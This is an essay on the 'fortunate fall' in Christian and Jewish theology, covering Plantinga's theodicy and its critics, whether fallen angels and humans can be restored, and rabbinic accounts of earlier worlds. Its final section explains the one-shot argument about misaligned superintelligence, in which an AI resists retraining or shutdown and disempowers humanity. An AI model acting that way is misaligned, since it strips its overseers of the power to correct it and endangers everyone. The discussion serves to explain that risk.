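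Echavarría allows that God might simply know that the worlds with an Incarnation are exactly the worlds with a fall. But middle knowledge is about what creatures would do, and the Incarnation is God's own act, so it is not obvious how this knowledge could rule out an Incarnation without sin. Leibniz thought that God chose this world mainly because the fall and the Incarnation came together in it. One way to develop his idea is to say that everything a person will ever do belongs to that person's essence. Adam's sin would then be part of what it is to be Adam, which would make it hard to blame him for it.

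Echavarría also objects to both readings on moral grounds. On either one, God seems to be using people to get something he wants, and if he knowingly creates some who will end up in hell, it is hard to believe he ever wanted to save them.

He prefers the infralapsarian readings. On the conditional one, God gives people free will so that they can accept his friendship, and leaves it open whether they will. They refuse, and God becomes man to win them back. If they had accepted, God would not have become man, which is what Aquinas thought.

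God does not have to be surprised by any of this. Echavarría suggests that God is outside time and sees every moment as present, so he sees Adam sin instead of predicting it. But what he sees depends on what Adam does, so presumably he cannot use this knowledge to decide whether to create Adam, as a Molinist God could. He controls how good the final outcome is, and some key events along the way, but not whether Adam sins. He therefore risks that people will sin, but not that their sin will defeat him.

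Echavarría thinks this makes God greater, just as a tennis player who can return every ball is more impressive than one who has rigged the match. He also mentions Tolkien's *Silmarillion*, in which the creator Ilúvatar answers each discord of the rebel Melkor with a more beautiful melody. The tennis comparison is reassuring only if God, like the player, can return every ball, and what he would need to be sure of that is a further question. Echavarría quotes Augustine in support, but Augustine would have seen no need for the risk, because he thought God could have made certain that Adam freely stayed good.

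Scotus had asked why a wise God would make his noblest work depend on something as vile as sin. Echavarría answers that doing so may be in God's character. Some people do extraordinary things only in an emergency, and in the Gospel parables a shepherd searches for one lost sheep and a father celebrates the return of a son who has wasted his money. Echavarría adds that there is nothing wrong with this, as long as nobody was owed the extraordinary thing. God would then resemble the brother who flies home for the appendicitis. The picture is attractive, but the parables only show how God treats people who are already lost, so they don't settle what he would have done if nobody had been.

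On Echavarría's fourth, retrospective reading, events go the same way, and God foreknows, controls and risks the same things. But the believer admits not knowing whether God would have become man for some other reason, such as friendship, if Adam had not sinned. The fall was the actual occasion of the Incarnation, and believers can be grateful for it as the woman is for her broken leg.

This is the easiest of the four claims to defend because it is the most limited. If the woman would have met the doctor at a party on Saturday anyway, all the break gained her was a few extra days of his company, and she spent weeks in plaster. She may still look back on it fondly. But if believers do not know what God would have done in an unfallen world, they cannot say that people are better off now than they would have been in that world. Echavarría still maintains that God permitted the sin "in order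 to" obtain the greater good. That is hard to reconcile with a God who did not want the sin and who, for all anyone knows, would have given people the same good without it.

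## Does the greater good justify permitting the fall?

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in his 2004 essay "Supralapsarianism, or 'O Felix Culpa'" that God permitted the fall because a world with a fall and a redemption is better than any world with neither. The essay offers a full theodicy, whereas Plantinga had made his name in the 1970s with a defence, which is a more cautious kind of argument.

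### The ranking of worlds

Plantinga pictures God choosing among possible worlds. A possible world is a complete history that could have happened, so there is one in which Adam eats the fruit, another in which he refuses it, and another in which God creates nobody at all. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams (2008), in *Plantinga on "Felix Culpa"*, and Burns (2014), in *Where the conflict really lies*, both set out the argument in detail. It goes roughly like this:

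1. God wants to create a very good world.
2. Any world that contains the Incarnation and the atonement is better than any world that lacks them.
3. Atonement requires sin, because otherwise there is nothing to atone for.
4. So all the best worlds contain sin.
5. So God had a good reason to create a world with sin in it, and that is why he created this one.

(The atonement is Christ's making amends for human sin by his death, which reconciles people with God.)

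The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Plantinga holds that God's goodness already makes every possible world very good, but this does not help God choose between them, because he exists in all of them. The worlds differ in what else they contain. Plantinga thinks that nothing else could match God's becoming a man and dying for people who had rejected him, and that no amount of ordinary happiness would equal it.

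Some invented scores show how the ranking works:

| World | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two people live, and neither sins | 20 |
| B | The same two people sin, and God leaves them to it | 5 |
| C | The same two people sin, and God redeems them | 60 |
| D | Twenty people live, and nobody sins | 200 |

World C is better than world A, so these two people make a better world by sinning and being redeemed than by staying innocent. Plantinga calls this the moderate value assumption. It allows D to be better than C, since D has ten times as many people. His strong value assumption, the second step above, requires C to be better than D and every other sinless world, however many happy people live there, so the atonement must have a value that no number of happy people can match.

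Plantinga also suggests that his argument needs only the weak assumption that some very good worlds contain the Incarnation and the atonement. Adams replies that this assumption is too weak, because it allows that every world like C could have a better counterpart in which the same people never sinned. If A scored 80, God would need some other reason for preferring C.

The argument also has to account for the amount of evil. One stolen fruit would seem to be enough sin to atone for, and the deacon at Easter gives thanks only for Adam's fault. In a 2011 book that Burns quotes, Plantinga answers that a remedy should be proportionate to the sickness, so a world in which God dies for sinners will contain a great deal of sin and suffering. He adds that nobody can tell how much the best worlds have to contain. That may well be true, but then the theodicy explains why there is some evil but not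 why there is this much.

### Throwing the children in the river

Plantinga himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that his God looks rather like a father who throws his children into a river so that he can heroically rescue them, or a doctor who spreads a disease so that he can fight it at the risk of his own life. Plantinga calls this "cosmic Munchausen syndrome by proxy", after the disorder in which a parent makes a child ill to be seen nursing it. God's own suffering does little to answer the objection, because the doctor also puts himself in danger and still endangers others.

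A Molinist like Plantinga can say that God does not throw anyone into the river. God is instead like a father who takes his children to the stretch of riverbank where he knows they will freely jump in. The father can truthfully say that he never touched them, but that probably does not clear him of blame.

Plantinga's main reply is that using people is not wrong in itself. Employers use their employees to get a job done, and employees use their employers to earn a living. But he says that employees, unlike the people God uses, agree to the arrangement and get paid.

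God could not have asked people for their consent before deciding to create them. Plantinga compares this to treating a patient in a coma, where doctors have to consider what the patient would say if he could. God knows what everybody would say. Some people would refuse, but Plantinga thinks that God may overrule them if they would refuse only because they did not know the facts or wanted the wrong things. He gives the example of loving mothers who make their unwilling eight-year-olds go to piano lessons.

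Plantinga thinks that suffering can benefit the people who suffer by improving their characters and bringing them closer to Christ, who suffered too. He cites Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian, who thought that people who have fallen and been redeemed can reach an intimacy with God that is available in no other way.

The father's decision to put his children in the water is easier to defend if they come out better off than before and could not have become so on dry land. That would be a good justification for the children who get out, but it does not cover any who drown.

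### Pharaoh's job, and Judas's

Adams agrees with Plantinga that God has no duties to his creatures and may do what he wants with what belongs to him, but she asks whether a God who behaved like this could be loving. God might be good at making worlds without being good to the people in them. Monet may need a blob of ugly green to make a painting beautiful, but people, unlike paint, mind being used this way.

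She also thinks the comparison with employment works against Plantinga. Kant said that we must not treat people merely as means, and Adams takes this to permit hiring people for fair wages but not hiring them, even with their consent, for work that is almost certain to wreck them. Yet on Plantinga's account God chose the career in which Pharaoh hardens his heart until his country is in ruins, and the one in which Judas betrays Christ. Unlike a child who sits through piano lessons and at least learns the piano, Judas does not get better at anything through his role, and Adams doubts that turning it down would show disordered affections.

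She calls the worst cases horrors, meaning evils so bad that anyone who suffers or commits one has reason to doubt whether their life can be a great good to them on the whole. In her view, Plantinga's account makes things worse for these people because it implies that God wanted a world with horrors in it and picked these people to suffer or commit them.

God might make it up to them later. Adams thinks a loving God would have to, and that for people this badly damaged it would mean healing them and remaking their characters, perhaps over a long time. But she is not sure this would be enough. She compares a God who makes a man a Hitler in this life for the sake of a better world, then turns him into a St Francis in the next, to a husband who beats his wife on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and brings her chocolates and roses on the other days.

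Adams supplies Plantinga's best reply, which is that anyone who saw God as he is might agree to anything he asked, as some of the early martyrs seem to have done. Julian of Norwich, a medieval English mystic, expected people in heaven to honour past sins as battle scars. Adams does not doubt that people would consent. But they might consent because they could see that God would never use them without making their lives good in the end, or because they were so overwhelmed that they would agree even if they got nothing. Consent from people who were overwhelmed would show that God is majestic, but not that he is kind. Consent from people who saw that their lives would be made good would save the theodicy, but only if God does repair the ruined life of everyone he uses, and Plantinga's essay leaves open whether God saves everyone.

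Adams has her own account of how God might repair ruined lives. By becoming man and dying on a cross, God joined people in their horrors, so that even the worst part of a life can belong to a friendship with him that is good for the person. She says people who escape horrors will have this friendship too, so nobody needs a horror in order to have it. Burns objects that a person with toothache is not comforted by learning that somebody else has it as well, and that if people can reach the same intimacy without horrors, God would have done better to spare everyone. The toothache comparison seems a little unfair, because company can matter a great deal to people in despair. The second objection is harder to answer, because Adams's account does not give God a reason for letting lives be ruined in the first place.

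### The same good for less

The table of worlds omits the one that Scotus believed God would have made, in which nobody sins and God becomes man anyway. Kevin Diller, another philosopher who replied to Plantinga in 2008, thinks such a world might be as good as one with a fall. This is the first of four objections by Diller that Burns reports. Diller says that the Incarnation is so valuable because it lets people live in closer communion with God, and that this doesn't require sin. Burns answers that communion with God is supposed to transform people, and that people who need transforming must already have something wrong with them. But getting to know somebody better can change a person who wasn't wicked beforehand.

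Plantinga would have to say that the extra value lies in the atonement. Diller's second objection is that God would have loved people just as deeply if they had never needed rescuing. Relationships that survive a disaster sometimes have a special quality, but it doesn't follow that the strongest marriages are those that included a divorce. Burns thinks this misses the point, because Plantinga values Christ's willingness to suffer and die rather than the display of love. But a man can be willing to die for his friends even if they never get into trouble, so if willingness is what counts, God had it without a fall. Plantinga does better to say that Christ's actual suffering and death are worth more than the willingness, and that only a fall could call for them.

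Diller's third objection concerns what God wants. In the free-will defence, God has to permit evil if he wants free creatures, and the evil itself does no good. In Plantinga's theodicy, the evil is part of the plan. A council that opens a swimming pool accepts that some bathers will get into difficulties, but one that opens a pool so that its lifeguards can win medals needs this to happen. Diller fears that people who believe in such a plan can no longer condemn evil as wholly opposed to the good. Burns mentions the reply that in both cases God knew what would happen. He did, but if no bather got into difficulties, only the second council's plan would fail.

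His fourth objection is close to Adams's, but he extends it to hell. He finds it hard to see how a loving God could let someone suffer for ever because the suffering is part of the best world God can get. Plantinga says that God would perhaps not permit suffering unless he could bring some good out of it for the sufferer. This is a reasonable answer for suffering that ends, but someone who suffers for ever has no time left in which to be compensated.

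Hud Hudson (2018) doubts that anybody could know the ranking. In Echavarría's summary, Hudson argues that we are in no position to rule out worlds that have no Incarnation or atonement but contain some comparable good. Plantinga can't easily object, because he makes a similar point about the limits of our knowledge elsewhere. He compares God's reasons to "no-see-ums", midges too small to see, and says that our failure to see a reason does not show that there isn't one. The same presumably applies to our failure to see a good that rivals the atonement.

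Echavarría replies that if a wise and good God decided on a world with both a fall and an Incarnation, a believer can infer that he must have had some reason for putting them together, even if nobody knows what it was. That is a sensible inference for a believer, but Plantinga claimed to know the reason, and Echavarría concedes that an appeal to unknown reasons is closer to a defence than to a theodicy.

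### A clash with the free-will defence

Plantinga's earlier defence answered J. L. Mackie, an atheist philosopher who argued that an almighty God could have made free people who always chose rightly. Plantinga replied that perhaps God couldn't. There are possible worlds in which Adam is free and never sins, but God cannot bring one about unless Adam cooperates, and perhaps Adam would freely do at least one thing wrong whichever sinless life God tried to give him. Plantinga calls this condition transworld depravity. The defence needs only the possibility that every creature God could have made has it.

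*Plantinga's Defence and His Theodicy are Incompatible* (Davis and Franks 2018) argues that this possibility ruins the theodicy. Christians believe that Jesus was human as well as divine, and that God created his human nature. By Plantinga's own test, then, Jesus might be depraved in this sense. If he were, he would have sinned whenever God tried to bring about a world in which he lived sinlessly and atoned for everyone else. A sinner cannot atone for others, so God could not have brought about any of the worlds that Plantinga ranks highest.

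Most Christians would reply that Jesus could not have sinned, because he was God. Davis and Franks answer that in that case he did not resist temptation freely, as Plantinga understands freedom, and deserves no credit for it. They also consider the philosopher Thomas Morris's suggestion that people can be tempted to do something impossible as long as they do not know it is impossible. For example, Jones may be tempted to lie to his head of department, unaware that the man died an hour ago. Davis and Franks point out that Jones is still the kind of person who tells lies, and only the man's death prevents him from telling this one.

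Even if they are right about temptation, their argument seems to have a gap, because they move from the claim that Jesus could have been transworld depraved to the claim that he is. But Plantinga, as Adams describes him, thinks that truths about what people would freely do could have been otherwise. So Jesus might be transworld depraved in some possible world but not in the actual one, in which case both the defence and the theodicy could stand.

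The two arguments differ on what God would prefer. In the defence, sin is a regrettable evil that God accepts for the sake of a greater good, and Plantinga grants Mackie's claim, at least for the sake of argument, that God would have created a sinless world if he could. In the theodicy, God could reject a sinless world even if he were able to create one. Adams points out that Plantinga can no longer grant Mackie's claim if he accepts the theodicy.

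Jesus is also an awkward case for the free will defence. If he was free although he could not sin, it is hard to see why God could not have made everybody like that. Augustine had the same difficulty. If Jesus could have sinned but never would have, then at least one human being was not transworld depraved. Plantinga can still say that all the others might have been, which is enough for a defence, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were.

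### Who gets the benefit

Suppose Plantinga is right about everything so far, and world C is worth 60 while world A is worth 20. The scores do not show how the 60 is divided between the two people. Each might have 30, or one might have 65 and the other minus 5.

Eleonore Stump, another American philosopher, would not accept the second division. A Christianity Today review of one of her books quotes her as requiring that, to justify suffering, a good must come primarily to the sufferer, greatly outweigh the suffering and be unobtainable without it. According to Adams, Plantinga rejected her view that a loving God would impose only the suffering that the sufferer needs, because he thought it too general. He was probably right about small sacrifices, since a decent person might put up with a toothache for somebody else's sake. It is less clear that anyone could decently be made to give up their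 whole life's happiness.

Stump applied her view to the fall in *The Image of God* (2022). She thinks that even if God has a good excuse for every evil, there may still be something to mourn, because the world could be sadder than it would have been without the fall. Vicens (2025), in *The problem with the problem of mourning*, rejects Stump's solution but explains why the problem worries her. A world that turned out worse than it might have would disappoint God, and people might reasonably wonder how an almighty and perfectly good creator could be disappointed.

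Stump replies that the fallen world is the better one. As Echavarría quotes her, the lives of people in grace are "more glorious" than they would have been without a fall, and she counts even their wounds and scars as part of what makes them perfect. According to the summary of her book in Reading Religion, the benefit that outweighs the suffering has to go to the sufferers. This avoids using one person for the sake of another, but Adams objects that if I cannot benefit without first being ruined, I am "a cursed kind of thing", and it is not obvious that God was kind to make me. Stump's claim also covers only people in grace, so it leaves out anyone who never accepts it.

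Haywood (2023), in *O Felix Culpa … Christus Resurréxit*, thinks that Plantinga's theodicy needs the resurrection as its climax. He argues that Christ's resurrection proves that horrors, though they abound, do not last for ever, and that any suffering in this life is slight compared with an eternity without any. In his dissertation, *Strengthening Alvin Plantinga's Felix Culpa Theodicy Through the Addition of Eschatological Hope* (2025), Haywood adds that the redeemed will for ever grow in their understanding of how much God loves them, because the evidence of what Christ did will always be in front of them. He offers this hope as an answer to both Adams and Diller.

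Haywood's hope of resurrection does help to answer the problem of suffering. If a horror lasts thirty years and the life after it never ends, the good in the sufferer's life can far outweigh the horror. Adams would say that this only balances the horror, as a lovely concert in the evening can make up for an hour at the dentist's without making that hour any better. The hope of resurrection also does less to show that people gained by the fall, because on Augustine's account they would have lived for ever if Adam had obeyed. The gain would have to come from understanding God's love, and Diller has already asked whether people could have learned that in some gentler way. Haywood's hope also doesn't help anyone who will not share in the eternity he describes.

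Plantinga blames Satan and other fallen spirits for natural suffering, and Burns discusses his example of the ichneumon wasp, whose young eat a live caterpillar from the inside. The greater good does not benefit the caterpillar. Suffering may sometimes improve people's character, but nobody thinks it improves a caterpillar's.

Echavarría sees only two ways for a supralapsarian to avoid the charge that God sacrifices some people for a good they never share. One is to deny that God wants everyone to be saved. The other is universalism, the belief that God eventually saves everyone, so that whatever good comes of the fall reaches the people who suffered for it. Many Christians regard both as unorthodox. Universalism suits Plantinga's purposes better, though Adams, herself a universalist, says that Plantinga would still have to explain how atonement heals the people whom horrors have ruined.

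On the infralapsarian readings, which Echavarría prefers, God has less to justify. He permits some people to be lost only because they refuse to be rescued, and he does not need their ruin for any purpose. He is like the council that opened the pool for people to swim in, which still has to justify opening it but can no longer cite the medals as a reason.

Plantinga's theodicy supports only a conditional claim. If the atonement is as great a good as he thinks, and God could not have given people anything as good without a fall, then a world with a fall may be the best kind there is. It would still not follow that God was good to everyone in it. That would require each person, considered separately, to benefit overall. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says it would have been better for his betrayer never to have been born. If that is literally true of Judas, he has no reason to call the fall fortunate,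 even though on Plantinga's account God chose his part in it.

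## Which failures in creation were held to be beyond repair?

Judas is the best-known human being whom God, on the traditional view, never restored. Augustine writes in the *Enchiridion* that God also left many angels in ruin for ever, because it pleased him to, after they rebelled under the devil. In his account, God chose to restore only part of the human race, and those people will take the rebels' places in heaven. Augustine does not know how many angels fell or how many people God will save, but he is sure that heaven will have at least as many citizens as before, and perhaps more.

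In restoration, somebody repairs the creature that failed, as God repairs the people he saves. In replacement, the maker gives up on the failed creature and puts another in its place, as God does with the fallen angels and as a company may do with a badly behaved AI model. Elevation means that things turn out better than if nothing had failed, and it can come with either restoration or replacement. For example, a driver who crashes may have his car mended or buy a new one, and in either case he may or may not end up better off than if he had never crashed.

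To call the fall fortunate is to claim that it raised humanity to a higher state than it would have reached otherwise. A more populous heaven would not prove this, because heaven might have held all the angels and the whole human race if neither the angels nor Adam had sinned.

Sinners cannot restore themselves. Augustine compares Adam with a suicide, who has to be alive to kill himself but cannot bring himself back to life. Adam used his free will to destroy it, and so lost what he needed to undo the damage. The comparison still allows for repair by someone else, and Christians believe that God raises the dead.

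God could presumably have restored the fallen angels too. Augustine points out that angels do not descend from a common ancestor, so the first rebel's guilt did not pass to the others, and many stayed loyal. Human beings, however, had all fallen. Augustine seems to think God could leave the fallen angels where they were because he still had the loyal ones, whereas without a rescue he would have had no people at all. This is a rather cold reason for abandoning someone, given that the shepherd in the parable went looking for one lost sheep when he still had ninety-nine.

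### Why the devil cannot be saved

Some later theologians wanted to show that God could not save the devil, not merely that he had declined to. Anselm, archbishop of Canterbury (d. 1109), argues this in *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"). He holds that only someone who was both God and man could make up for human sin, so only someone who was both God and angel could make up for the sin of the angels. God could meet that condition by becoming an angel, but Anselm thinks a rescuer must also belong to the same family as those he rescues. Christ could help people because he was descended from Adam, as they are, while a God-angel would not be related to any other angel.

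Anselm adds that nobody tempted the angels, so they would have to rise again without help, which they cannot do. This is the weakest of his reasons, since someone who falls without being pushed can still be helped up. Aquinas also thought that the highest of the rebel angels had led the lower ones astray, in which case most of the demons did have a tempter.

Anselm says that Christ's death far outweighs all the sins of men and angels. On his account, it still cannot redeem the fallen angels, because it is the wrong kind of atonement for them.

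When Boso asks why God could not replace the fallen angels with new ones, Anselm answers that the new angels would have to be just what the fallen ones would have been if they had stayed loyal. The fallen angels would then have remained good without seeing anyone punished, but new angels would know about the rebels' punishment and so deserve less credit for staying good. Anselm concludes that human beings must take the fallen angels' places. It is hard to see why the same objection does not exclude humans, who also know about the devil's punishment. But Anselm is right that a replacement cannot simply repeat the first attempt, because it comes into a world where the first attempt has failed.

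Anselm denies that the loyal angels gained from the revolt. If they could become secure only by watching the wicked suffer, some angel would have had to fall, which he thinks absurd. He is less sure whether human beings gained from it. If heaven had its full number of angels at the start, God made human beings only to replace those who fell. If it was never full, God made them partly to complete the number. In the first case, every saved person owes his place to another's damnation, the kind of thing Scotus hoped nobody would have reason to be glad about.

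In the *Summa* article *Whether the will of the demons is obstinate in evil?*, Aquinas says that the demons are fixed in evil because of the kind of creature they are, not because their sin was so grave. People reason in steps and can go back over them, so they can drop a choice and make the opposite one. Angels, as *Aquinas on the Fixity of the Will After Death* explains, see how premises and conclusion are related in a single act. An angel is free before it chooses, but afterwards it holds to its choice as firmly as we hold that a whole is greater than its part.

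God's infinite mercy does not help the demons, because God forgives those who repent and demons cannot repent. Aquinas thinks people reach the same condition when they die.

On this account, the demons' condition results from how well they think, since they have nothing left to reconsider. But then it is hard to explain how they went wrong in the first place. Aquinas thought a will could go wrong only if the intellect made some error or failed to attend to something, and if an angel overlooked something once, it is unclear why the angel could never notice it later.

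Scotus rejected the whole account. According to *The Angelic Will*, he held that the demons committed many mortal sins, could have repented after each one, and finally became fixed in evil because of God's decree. In *De veritate*, Aquinas gives three causes of the demons' condition and puts divine justice first, so even he did not rely only on the nature of angels. Braekman (2023), in *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology*, cites the historian Tobias Hoffmann for the view that Aquinas's most mature account combines the fixed will with God's not granting the grace of conversion.

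If God could grant that grace but does not, the demons are not strictly beyond repair. Augustine would have to agree, given his view of God's power over evil wills. Only Anselm seems to have an argument that God could not save them, and that argument depends on his rule about families.

### Origen's hope

Origen, a Christian theologian who died in about 254, hoped that God would repair everyone. In *De principiis* ("On First Principles"), he reasons that the end of things will be like their beginning, when all rational creatures were united with God. Only God is good by his very being. Creatures have goodness as an added quality, so they can lose it and regain it, and some lost more than others. Higher beings will teach lower ones over many ages, and painful punishments will be part of the training.

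Origen warns his readers that he is exploring the question, not laying down doctrine. He leaves them to judge whether the devil's followers are still free enough to turn back or whether long habit has made wickedness their nature. Later in the book he is bolder, saying that when God destroys the last enemy, death, he will destroy its hostile will and not the being he made. Origen reasons that the Creator can restore anything, and that he made things so that they would exist.

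Origen's God therefore restores everything and replaces nothing. He does not obviously elevate anything either, if the end is only like the beginning.

According to Braekman, Augustine objected that Origen contradicts scripture, since in Matthew's Gospel Jesus speaks of an eternal fire prepared for the devil and his angels. Jerome complained that Origen thought demons could become human, suffer in human bodies and regain the rank of angels. In 543 the emperor Justinian condemned the belief that God would restore the demons and the wicked, and ten years later a church council at Constantinople named Origen among the heretics.

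Aquinas had a better objection than the quotations. If every will can always change direction, as Origen needs for the devil to be able to return to God, then the saints in heaven can fall. Origen might reply that they would have learned their lesson, but on his account they had already fallen once from a state much like the one they will return to.

Augustine's second freedom, the inability to sin, would solve the problem of restored creatures falling again, because God could give it to everyone he brought back. Augustine did not want his doctrine used this way. But if God can make a redeemed murderer permanently good, it is hard to see what would stop him from doing the same for a demon, other than his own decision not to.

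### Starting again

In Genesis, God comes close to destroying the human race and starting again. He sees that people think of nothing but evil, regrets having made them, and sends a flood to drown them, along with the animals. He spares Noah, Noah's family and enough animals to breed from. When the water goes down, he promises never to send such a flood again, and makes the rainbow a sign of the promise. Augustine, who thought that nothing could change God's plans, could not take God's regret literally.

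The Flood replaces most of humanity but keeps some of the old stock, which still has the old fault. *The Flood and Creation* (Schorsch, 2004) quotes a translation in which God promises never again to destroy every living being "since the devisings of man's mind are evil from his youth", which is more or less why he sent the Flood. In the next chapter, Noah gets drunk and lies in his tent.

Schorsch, a rabbi and historian, concludes that God settles for less than perfection and binds himself to what exists. Since God has given up replacing people, he can only restore them or put up with them. Schorsch also quotes an old rabbinic remark that the dough must be embarrassed when the baker himself testifies that it is bad. He reads this as partly a criticism of the baker.

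Rabbi Abbahu, who taught in Caesarea in the third century, thought that God made and scrapped one world after another before making ours. God then said of ours, "This one pleases me; those did not please me." His view appears in a passage of Genesis Rabbah, a collection of rabbinic comments on Genesis, that the source sheet *Prior Worlds* translates. The rabbis had noticed that Genesis has "and there was evening" on the first day, where they expected a command, "let there be evening". One of them inferred that time already existed, and Abbahu went further by proposing earlier worlds. Later writers put the number of lost worlds at 974 or 1,000.

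In Abbahu's account, God keeps nothing of the worlds he replaces. Whether this was worse than the Flood depends on whether anyone lived in them, which Abbahu does not say. A commentator in the same source sheet denies that God made those worlds. On his reading, God considered various plans, found them inadequate and thought of a better one. Nobody would have been hurt, but God would not have recovered from a failed creation either, because he never made one.

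*Prior Worlds*, a modern retelling with notes by the folklorist Howard Schwartz, draws the conclusion the commentator avoided, that God's earlier creations were somehow in error. Schwartz also describes two later rabbis who disliked the idea of a total loss. Much like Origen, Levi Yitzhak of Berditchev insisted that whatever God creates exists for ever. Kalonymus Kalman Shapira, the rebbe of the Warsaw Ghetto, taught that God built the present universe out of the broken pieces of the old ones. Our world would then replace the earlier worlds and, in a sense, restore what they were made from.

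### The remedy that came first

The Talmudic tractate Pesachim lists seven things that God created before the world: the Torah, repentance, the Garden of Eden, Gehenna (the place of punishment), the Throne of Glory, the Temple and the name of the Messiah. For repentance, it cites Psalm 90, which says that God existed before the mountains and, in the next verse, that he tells people to repent.

Later storytellers explained why repentance had to be created before the world. *Tzimtuzm & Teshuva* reproduces a story from the Zohar, the chief work of Jewish mysticism, in which God consults the Torah before making Adam. The Torah objects that man will sin and be unable to bear the punishment, so God's work will be wasted. God answers that he created repentance before he created the world. In *Pirkei DeRabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval retelling of the Bible, the Torah warns that unless God is patient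 with man, man might as well never come into the world. God asks whether he is called slow to anger for nothing, and begins gathering dust to make Adam.

Like Augustine's God, he knows what is coming and goes ahead because he has a remedy ready. But this remedy is repentance, which sinners do themselves. Adin Steinsaltz, a modern rabbi quoted in *Let My People Know*, takes the story to mean that the chance to change one's life is older than the human race. Augustine would reply that Adam's descendants cannot repent until God revives their wills. Aquinas's demons could not repent at all, because repentance requires the ability to change one's mind.

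Repentance usually means restoration, as its Hebrew name, *teshuvah* or "return", suggests. Elsewhere in the Talmud, Rabbi Abbahu claims more for it, saying that the perfectly righteous cannot stand where penitents stand. This comes close to the idea of the happy fault. Rabbi Yohanan, in the same discussion, ranks the righteous higher. Neither of them says there that God let people sin so that they could repent, and the rabbis who listed repentance among the first things God made also listed Gehenna.

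## Why might misaligned superintelligence allow no second attempt?

In the Zohar's story, God prepares a remedy before he makes anyone who could need it. People who build complicated things usually rely on a simpler remedy, which is to try again. If a bridge sways or a drug makes patients ill, somebody finds out why and changes the design. Some writers on AI fear that a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody able to do this. Their reasoning, the one-shot argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

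1. At some point people will build an AI, or a group of AIs, that could disempower humanity if it tried.
2. Until then, people can test their methods of alignment only on AIs that could not.
3. The change in conditions may break methods that worked in every test.
4. If the methods break and AI does disempower humanity, nobody who shares the makers' ends will be able to correct the error.
5. So people have to get alignment right the first time it really matters, with methods they have never tried under those conditions.

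An AI could disempower people by killing them all, or by leaving them alive with no say in what happens next.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because anyone who runs an AI that could take over the world is no longer just running a test. The conclusion is only that people get one try, not that they will fail. Someone who expects them to fail has to show that the "may" in premise 3 should be "probably will", and much of the disagreement is over whether anyone has shown this.

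### A problem without trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted misfortunes by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a death is personal and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It threatens a catastrophe that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

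People learned to cope with epidemics and car accidents by experiencing many of them. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors." One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence. Somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

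Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic explosion, in 1945, because some people feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, which would have left no chance to try again. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have done this, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time.

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted a list of "lethalities" whose central claim is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the passage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky thinks that if people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a century which ideas worked,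 so he is not claiming there that the problem is beyond human ability.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call the time when people can still survive their mistakes "Before" and the time when they cannot "After". In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI's mind is likely to change a good deal as it becomes superintelligent. Any cleverer successors it builds will probably differ again from the minds researchers have studied. To apply what they learned Before, researchers must therefore rely on a theory of how minds change, which they cannot properly test until After. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that people can learn from their failures only Before, because After, "failure kills the observer".

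### The update that ended all updates

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and Murphy's Law is that anything that can go wrong will.) He suggests calling the problem "irretrievability" because he thinks people keep misunderstanding "one shot". Most of the essay is about three disasters that did not involve AI.

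In August 1975 NASA launched Viking 1 towards Mars. Viking 1 and its sister probe together cost about a billion dollars. Nobody could repair the lander in person after launch, so the engineers built it to accept new software by radio. It worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to fail. On 11 November 1982 the engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The old software ran the battery for a fixed time after each charge, whereas the new software would stop at a minimum voltage.

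The update also overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive another update to correct the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing and regain contact, but they never heard from Viking 1 again.

The battery fault was recoverable because the engineers could fix it by radio, as they might other faults, but they could not fix the radio link itself that way. Yudkowsky compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless, so a plane that loses its wings is as heavy as ever. Likewise, the lander was always millions of miles from the nearest engineer, and that distance mattered again once the link failed.

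AI developers rely on being able to retrain a system or switch it off, much as the Viking engineers relied on their radio link to the spacecraft. The engineers broke that link by accident. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have a reason to deliberately stop developers from retraining it or switching it off, since they would use those powers to change its goals.

Viking 1 is an odd example of failure, though, because it was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars and had worked there for six years before the update that cut off contact. It shows how people can lose the power to correct a machine, but also that careful people sometimes get something very difficult right the first time.

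### A valve and a forest

Mars Observer failed at the first attempt. NASA launched it in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the long weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted.

Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate how a change in conditions can break something that seemed to work. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics essentially exactly, but nobody could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

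NASA could still build probes after it lost Mars Observer, and in 1996 it launched a replacement, Mars Global Surveyor, with versions of several of the lost instruments. According to premise 4, people would lose the ability to build such replacements to a misaligned superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. The French left a gap at the Ardennes, a region of thick forest. They expected an army to need at least three days to get through it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the forest faster than the French could respond, and France fell without a chance to go back and extend the line.

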